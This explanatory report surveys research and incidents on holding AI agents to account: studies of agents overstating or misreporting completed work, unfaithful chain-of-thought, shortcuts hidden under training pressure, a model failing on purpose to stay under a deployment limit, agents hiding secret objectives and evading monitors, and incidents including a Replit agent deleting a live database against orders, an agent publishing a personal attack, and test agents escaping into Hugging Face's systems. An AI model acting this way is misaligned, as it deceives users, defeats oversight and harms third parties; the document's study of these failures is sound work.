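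The model that judged the claims was too lenient for the study to be used to estimate how many are false. Its verdicts implied that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support, but the researchers treat that number as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The omission figure still holds, because leniency can only make reports look more complete than they are. The figures for abandoned plans depend on a different step, in which a model extracted planned actions from the agent's prose, and that step passed a separate check.

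The claims judged by hand are still useful as examples. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but according to its log, it had only inspected earlier test runs and read files.

### Reviews that were not complete

It is easier to identify a false report if the task has a requirement that software can check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection and then checked which files they had looked at. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

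- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the settings of a company's computing infrastructure
- deciding whether payments software is ready for release
- checking a set of mathematical proofs
- planning a software team's next period of work

Each collection contains 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. The tested commercial models can take in a whole collection at once, so the tasks are long but feasible. The instructions also asked agents to report how they had scoped their review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files left out something the user had asked for.

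The standard for coverage was generous, since a file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file reached the agent through any tool. Software measured the coverage, and a language model then judged whether the agent had admitted any gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a full review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks on security grounds. This left 1,140 runs.

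Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the runs. They claimed to have covered everything in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. These reviews made up 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews and about 55 per cent of all runs.

| Model | Covered every file (% of runs) | Claimed a full review (% of incomplete reviews) | Left the gap out (%) | Admitted the gap (%) |
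|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 74 | 9 | 18 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
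| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 41 |

When their reviews were incomplete, the models misled users in different ways. Grok seldom claimed a full review but usually did not mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a full review. Opus misled the user in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models.

The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that covered every file still missed 32.4 per cent of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but the admission gave their users reason to check again.

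Smyth and colleagues then tested whether dividing the work helps. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the task and report back. Requiring subagents raised average coverage from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent of files, and the share of defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. A company would get better reviews by using subagents, but would still have reason to check any claim that a review was complete.

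These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to every task. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Still, the agents could have avoided every misleading report by admitting they had not read everything.

### False claims in ordinary work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or could not establish it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and two or more in 100 of those.

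To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the researchers also studied cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, which overlap slightly:

| Category | Share of claims | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished work, conditions the code does not handle, a partial check presented as proof that something works | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
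| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities, actions or test results | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unproven causes, incorrect rules about how software behaves | The agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in test mode, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The wrong source, object or version | The agent reported that a fix was part of a pull request that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

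Most of these agents had done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Real work makes such reports harder to distrust, because a reader who checks the tests will find that they passed. In the email case, the agent could truthfully report that a colleague approved the email and still be wrong to add that the disclosure was authorised.

Correcting these problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The examples come from disputes, so the table cannot show which unnoticed errors are most common.

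In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. This study has the same limit, because the percentage covers only visible disagreements and leaves out false reports that the developer believed.

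They also found that this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of disagreements fell. False reports may therefore have declined more slowly than other faults, rather than become more frequent. If we look separately at agents inside code editors and agents that developers run from a command line, the growth is not statistically clear in either group. Some of it may come from greater use of command-line agents, because misreporting makes up a larger share of their problems.

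Tang and colleagues' data include sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from Tang and colleagues' list. The agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own sessions, although OverclaimBench supports their findings with separate data.

People may also be poor at noticing the most serious failures. In Mittal and colleagues' study, 73 users read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered more serious also seemed harder to notice, and they rated false accounts of the agent's actions as both serious and hard to notice. Many planned to respond to such failures by checking the agent's work themselves, which would use up some of the time they had hoped to save.

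### Work other than coding

Most of this evidence comes from coding and file review, and it may not apply to an agent that mainly writes emails. The best evidence from other kinds of work is *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A database recorded whether the agent had made the right changes. In 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. A customer might read that a refund was on its way when the agent had never issued one. Agents falsely claimed success in about 6 per cent of all the conversations, including the successful ones.

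In the telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was only 3 per cent of failures. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false reports, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove it. The result is consistent with the general idea that agents' reports are more reliable when someone else can check them.

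When agents write research papers, they sometimes attach real results to the wrong description. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run.

None of these studies shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and suggest that training may reward a report that looks complete because graders cannot always tell it from finished work. An agent may also lose track of what it has done. These two causes have the same effect on the recipient of a false report but need different remedies. An agent that has lost track needs better access to its records, while one that was rewarded for false claims needs different training.

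### Tying claims to evidence

The most direct remedy is to require a source for each claim. *TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence in an agent's answer to include an exact quotation from the output of a tool. Software can check that the quotation is genuine more easily than it can check that the quotation supports the sentence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a code-checking tool printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and the agent reported that everything was clean. The agent could have quoted that line exactly and still been wrong, because the tool prints the same summary when it has found errors.

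*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) connects claims to evidence in a diagram. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow links back to the files, actions and tests behind it. In one example, the diagram showed which test covered which part of a new function, while the agent reported in its final message only that the tests had passed. A language model draws many of the links and may get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available. They demonstrated the system on two tasks but did not measure whether it helps reviewers find errors.

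Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program that looks for each number from a paper in the agent's result files and checks whether the surrounding text matches the right experiment. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to their source. Checking only that a number occurs somewhere in the files would have let through 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. But the program certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate is no more than a reason for a person to check the claim.

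A second model can also compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this by checking for the kinds of error in their table. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without this guidance, the same model found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani had less success with AI judges, which tended to accept the claims of agents that ended confidently. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, while a simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83.

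An agent can also check itself before it reports. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict false reports from a model's internal activity. When the risk is high, the system tells the agent to review its evidence and correct its report or disclose what it could not do. This reduced false reports of completion by 40.6 per cent on average. The experiments used three small open models, and the failures came from tasks that lacked a necessary file or tool, so the method may work differently for a large model that has skipped some of its reading. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

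Yang and colleagues propose that reports should name the version of the work they describe, the conditions of each check and whatever remains unverified. A short report from the office agent might read: "I sent the second draft, which included Ms Okafor's address. A colleague approved it at 9.08. I have no record of what the colleague saw." The officer could check the first two statements against the log and take the third as a reason to speak to the colleague. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

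If a company rewards agents for their reports but penalises only false claims, an agent can score well by claiming very little or qualifying everything. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The accurate report should score best, and the score for the work itself should be the same in all three cases.

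## Whether agents can give true reasons and admit faults

A log can show whether a colleague approved the office agent's email, but it can't show whether the agent kept Ms Okafor's address because the courier needed it. To check a reason like that, the privacy officer needs an experiment or grounds for thinking the agent gives its reasons faithfully.

### Planted hints

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the text so far. The explanation can therefore fit the answer well without describing how the model reached it.

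Nobody can look up a model's real reason for an answer, so researchers give it a reason they know about. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation ought to mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 would mention hints that influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, option (A) was correct in every worked example the model was shown beforehand. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models argued for the wrong answers while hardly ever mentioning the hints. Researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on models that write out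 long reasoning before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent.

The experiments showed that a detailed and sensible explanation can leave out the deciding factor, although all four models are now obsolete and answering quiz questions with hints is very different from office work. The experiments can't show that an explanation is complete, because one that mentions the hint may still leave out an influence the researchers did not plant.

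### An account given during the act

The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions, is an account given during the act. It has two advantages over an explanation written afterwards. The agent wrote it before anybody complained, and if the problem was hard enough, the agent needed the written steps to solve it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chain of thought is under no pressure except to be useful for the task.

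Suppose the office agent wrote after the block: "The check looks for phone numbers. I'll remove the number and leave the address." The log would contain the same two drafts even without this note, but the note gives the officer evidence that the agent was trying to get past the check and had not considered whether to send the address at all.

This evidence becomes weaker if training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

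Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during the run. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. This was one small run, and not part of any production model. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

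A company that runs agents may face the same temptation. It can safely read an agent's reasoning and block actions based on it. But if it also trains the agent to avoid reasoning that mentions getting round a rule, the agent may learn to get round the rule without mentioning it.

The other advantage of the chain of thought, that the model needs the written steps, is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

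Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the causes at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. The better a model predicts text after its first stage of training, the better it reasons without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can increase its control over what it writes in its reasoning, as can training on text from other models. In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

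UK AISI measured this control by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

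For many everyday decisions, the loss may be smaller than these results suggest. A person takes a few seconds to decide whether to leave an address in an email, and older models could probably have made that choice without writing anything down, so their chains of thought could always have omitted it. The loss is greater for long and difficult plans, because an investigator could once expect to find the main steps in writing. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for greater capability.

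### Confessions

A confession is an account given afterwards. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce them, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method:

1. The model answers the user as usual. During training, the answer earns a reward for being correct, helpful, safe and so on.
2. A further instruction asks the model for a confession. It must list everything the answer should have satisfied, including requirements the user only implied, and assess whether the answer satisfied each one. It must also list any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
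3. A second scoring model rewards the confession for honesty alone. It looks at whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
4. The score for the confession never changes the score for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever it earned by cheating.

The last step looks perverse, but the method depends on it. Let $T$ be the reward the model has already earned by cheating, $p$ the chance that an honest admission satisfies the second scorer, and $q$ the chance that a false denial does. If a satisfactory confession is worth 1, the model can expect

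$$\text{admit}=T+p,\qquad \text{deny}=T+q.$$

Admitting has a higher expected reward than denying whenever $p>q$, however much reward the model got by cheating. If the model lost that earlier reward, $T$, by admitting, then admitting would have the higher expected reward only when $p>T+q$. With $T=1$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the expected reward would be 0.9 for admitting and 1.5 for denying, so the model would learn to deny.

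Barak and colleagues explain why $p$ should usually be larger than $q$. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating is then more likely to succeed than an honest attempt. The second scorer may be just as easy to fool, so a denial might also succeed half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code that fools the tests, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward. OpenAI treats this as an assumption to test, because lying would become easier if the model lied well enough or the scorer were bad enough.

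OpenAI tested it by deliberately using a weak scorer for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternate. The scorer was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the scorer caught fewer of the bad answers, but the model admitted more of its failures, reaching nearly 100 per cent by the end.

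Across a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 per cent of its answers. An officer would want to know what share of its faults it failed to confess, which depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have concealed or missed about 9 per cent of its faults if it had misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44 per cent if it had misbehaved in a tenth.

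It is also unclear how much of the result comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When nothing had gone wrong, the untrained model already reported so correctly most of the time. When something had gone wrong, the biggest change was that the trained model explicitly reported failing an instruction, while the untrained model had often reported being unsure. This is useful to an account-taker, but it may reflect greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions.

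The method also doesn't fit Bovens's definition of accountability well, because it gets a truthful account by removing the consequences for giving one. The company can still face consequences, and it can still restrict the agent's access. But if developers used the confessions to penalise the model's answers in later training, the two rewards would no longer be separate. Google's experience suggests that the model might then confess less often without committing fewer faults.

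### Training an agent to admit what it was told to hide

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, started with a model that lies when questioned. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second one that they told it to keep secret. In one case, the agent had to book flights and a restaurant for visitors to a conference, and secretly use only American Airlines even though it cost far more. In another, it had to organise a day trip and secretly share the user's location with an outside address.

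Li and colleagues' remedy, self-report fine-tuning, further trains a finished model on a small set of examples that don't involve secret tasks. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one, so the whole training set was 770 short exchanges. In each exchange, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

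The habit carried over to the secret tasks, which ran for 20 to 150 turns. Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives that a model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0 because it denied everything. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98 and falsely admitted to a secret objective at most 1 per cent of the time. Further questions drew out between 28 and 100 per cent of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original. The result stayed the same on three of the four tasks when the instructions gave the model an innocent objective to use as a cover story.

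Two variations help explain why the training worked. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, without training it to give the false answers, it no longer revealed any details. The model seems to need practice at admitting its own errors. In the second variation, they used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to admit these errors largely failed because it believed its answers were right. Training it to report what it believed, even when that was false, restored much of the effect.

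The training did not make the agent behave better. It completed its secret tasks about as often as before and evaded monitoring about as well. When instructions from the operator and the user conflicted, it followed the operator's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before the training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of its candour may be disobedience, since the operator had told it to keep the secret.

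### What an agent cannot confess

An agent can admit only the faults it notices. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. If the office agent doesn't treat a home address as private data, it will honestly but wrongly report that it followed the privacy policy. The list of requirements in a confession offers some protection. If "do not send private data outside the company" is missing from the list, the officer can see that the agent never considered it. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions may still miss problems nobody thought to ask about, though a chain of thought might reveal them by accident.

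A confession may also be a plausible guess, since a model can read the record of its own work and infer what probably went wrong, as any other reader could. Barak and colleagues hope that a model can do better because, while confessing, it has access to the internal activity that produced its answer. They had not yet tested this by comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work.

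Li and colleagues also report results that give some reason for doubt. They questioned the fine-tuned model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected the secret objectives almost as well, although it recovered fewer details and was no longer robust to the cover story. The fine-tuned model had not done these tasks, so it could not have been remembering them. The secret objective was in the instructions it was shown, and it only had to read the objective and be willing to repeat it. An agent that picked up a bad aim during training would have no such text to read, and might be unable to describe the aim.

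An inference from the record can still be right, and it may be all the officer needs to identify faults, but it is less useful for identifying reasons. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions state that the model will not go into use if it scores above 50 per cent, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. In many of its incomplete confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. When OpenAI tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

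### Who shapes the reasons

The reasons an agent gives also depend on who trained and instructed it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, showed this with three small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They fine-tuned one version of each on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and another on rules rewritten to break those norms. They then gave all the versions dilemmas in which the model had to choose an action and justify it. In one, an auditor discovers that executives have interfered in a decision. The original LLaMA chose to reveal this for transparency. The version trained on the rewritten rules chose to report that the investigation had found no issues, to "maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage".

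Two of the researchers sorted samples of the justifications by type without knowing which version had produced them. Of the original LLaMA's answers, 40 per cent cited safety rules and another 40 per cent cited moral principles. After the norm-breaking training, 85 per cent cited self-interest. After the same training, about 65 per cent of Pixtral's answers cited self-interest, while Qwen's still mostly gave moral reasons.

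Instructions had just as much influence. The norm-breaking LLaMA gave only moral justifications when a prompt stressed honesty and fairness, and 85 per cent of the original model's justifications were self-interested when a prompt carried the opposite message. Each of these percentages is based on about 20 answers. The norm-breaking training texts were also longer than the others, and another model had written them, so their style may explain part of the effect.

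Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people should treat such justifications as testimony. They set aside whether the stated reasons are the real ones, because holding someone accountable means judging the explanation they offer, and even an explanation made up afterwards is evidence of the norms a model has absorbed. This is partly right, but courts test testimony before relying on it, and a company that can choose its agent's reasons by rewriting a prompt can do something close to coaching a witness. If the office agent justifies every email by citing privacy, the officer should ask to see its instructions before being reassured.

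The study also gives a reason not to rely on how an account reads. In a separate test on everyday situations, 63 per cent of the norm-breaking LLaMA's responses were wrong by the reference norms but internally consistent, compared with 8 per cent for the original. Consistent excuses are harder to contest than muddled ones, which invite further questions.

### Checking the accounts

The officer can check each kind of account against something, although the checks differ a good deal in strength.

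| Account | What the officer can check it against | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given when asked | The facts it mentions; repeated runs with the stated reason removed | Causes that nobody thought to test |
| Chain of thought | The actions that followed it; repeated runs with the reasoning altered | Reasoning that the agent never wrote down |
| Confession of a fault | The log and the rule in question | Faults that neither the agent nor the officer recognised |
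| Admission of a hidden aim | The agent's instructions, if the company kept them | Aims that came from training |

Confessions of faults are the easiest to check, because the agent names a specific action and the rule it broke. If it confesses that it sent the second draft without consulting a manager, which the policy requires, the officer can confirm this in minutes. A report that admits no faults is much weaker evidence. To find out how far to trust such reports, the company could give the agent tasks with known faults and tasks without any, then count how many faults it misses and how many it invents.

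Checking a reason takes longer. Suppose the officer suspects that the agent kept the address because its instructions asked for full contact details, not because of the courier. The company can restart the agent from the moment of the block in a copy of its systems. If the address stayed in 19 of 20 runs without the courier, but only three of 20 runs with the courier and without the instruction, the courier would be a poor explanation, however sensible it sounded. Such results would show why the agent usually keeps the address in that situation, which is strong evidence about the original email but not quite proof.

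The same approach works for the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If someone rewrites the office agent's reasoning to argue for removing the address and the agent still keeps it, the written reasoning probably didn't determine the decision.

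The officer could also ask a different model the same questions, giving it only the log. If both give the same answer, the agent's answer may contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the log. The wording of the questions also matters. Li and colleagues learned the most from their agent when they began with a multiple-choice question and then asked for details, and the least when they asked whether it was causing harm. "Did you follow the rule on approvals?" is therefore likely to get a more useful answer than "Did you do anything wrong?"

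Most of these checks depend on what the company has kept. To repeat the run, it needs the agent's instructions, the state of its tools and the same version of the model. If the provider has since withdrawn that version, the officer can read the agent's reasons but cannot test them.

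## Who gave an account when agents caused harm

People harmed in real incidents have usually had much less information than the privacy officer in the email case. The public record of four incidents is detailed enough to show who asked for an account, who gave one and what followed.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there told Moffatt they could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not grant the fare after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot linked to.

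Moffatt bought two flights, applied for a refund in time and spent months asking for it. In February 2023 they sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. This was a fair account of what had gone wrong, but Air Canada did not offer a refund with it.

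Moffatt then took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an idea it called "a remarkable submission". People often wrongly report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website.

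The ruling supports the view that organisations must answer for their software. It also shows that a tribunal may order a remedy with little explanation of what went wrong. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and nobody established why it gave the wrong answer. The screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

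Air Canada's failure to provide evidence counted against it twice. It relied on contract terms but did not supply their text, so that defence failed. It also denied Moffatt's figure of about $380 for the bereavement fare without giving its own. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that Air Canada had withheld the evidence because the evidence would not have helped its case. A court could draw the same inference about a company that fails to produce its agent's log without a good explanation. That would give companies a reason to keep logs even where no law requires it.

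The chatbot was barely an agent, since it only answered questions. But if a company must answer for wrong advice on its website, there seems to be little reason to excuse it when its software also acts on that advice.

### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives.

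Lemkin questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its answers. The agent admitted that it had run the command without permission and wrote that it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he then restored it.

The agent therefore described its fault correctly but was wrong about the remedy. The mistake about the remedy mattered more because it could have led Lemkin to give up on recovering the data, which he could already see was gone. Smyth and colleagues found with file reviews that agents' reports are often misleading, but they usually make the work look better than it was, while this one made the damage look worse. Nobody can use a screenshot to check the agent's explanation that it panicked. The explanation reads like something a frightened employee would write, which may be why the model produced it.

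Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised changes. Replit then separated the databases that its agent uses for development from the live ones, and made it easier to restore a backup. These are guarantees of non-repetition, and they do not depend on why the agent ran the command, because the separation keeps the agent from reaching the live database.

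The public record consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts. Without the full log, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent checked for backups before it said the data could not be restored, or guessed.

### The OpenClaw agent

In February 2026 an agent built with OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on Shambaugh titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source".

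The agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, where it described itself as "a scientific coding specialist". Shambaugh and other programmers knew what it had done from the public record of the refused code and the agent's posts. But for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it, whom *Auditable Agents* would call the responsible party.

In the meantime, the agent was the only party available to answer. It published an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. An agent that can give its own account can also reach readers before other accounts do. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog and not to Shambaugh's account or the original exchange.

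Nguyen and colleagues tried out their framework of conditions that make accountability impossible by applying its 20 questions to this case. They used three public sources: OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an academic analysis of the software's security. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The other three were people deferring to the system's judgement, claims that AI is beyond control, and profit taking priority over accountability. They call these "not detected" rather than absent, because a condition might leave no trace in public documents.

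Some of the obstacles raised in the answers are real. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability, and nobody has to register an agent before running it. The attack also came too soon after the refusal for anyone to intervene.

Other answers are weaker because they confuse the OpenClaw project with this particular agent. Nguyen and colleagues answer that the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene, since OpenClaw has no central off switch. That is true of the project, but whoever ran this agent could presumably have turned it off, and they also say that the operator could have prevented the attack. They answer the question of whether the actor has legal personhood by noting that nobody pursued a legal remedy. But the operator may well have been a person whom Shambaugh could have sued if anyone had known who it was.

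They also argue that the agent cannot learn from consequences, because it submitted code elsewhere after its apology. A second attack would have been much better evidence, since the attack was the harm and submitting code did not repeat it.

The lack of an identified operator explains more of this case than the count of 17 does. Websites that let agents publish could address that gap by requiring each agent to name someone who will answer for it, as a number plate identifies a car's keeper. The count is also hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues have not yet applied the questions to other systems, and they accept that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised it.

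### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, which together show what people at each company knew and when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report.

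| Date in 2026 | What people learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone had taken over an internal service, and shut the service down; testing resumed two days later |
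| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved |

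Hugging Face could describe the attack well before anyone could attribute it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its staff first tried to analyse this record with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and reconstructed the events in hours. They reported the intrusion to the police and wrote that they did not know which model had driven it.

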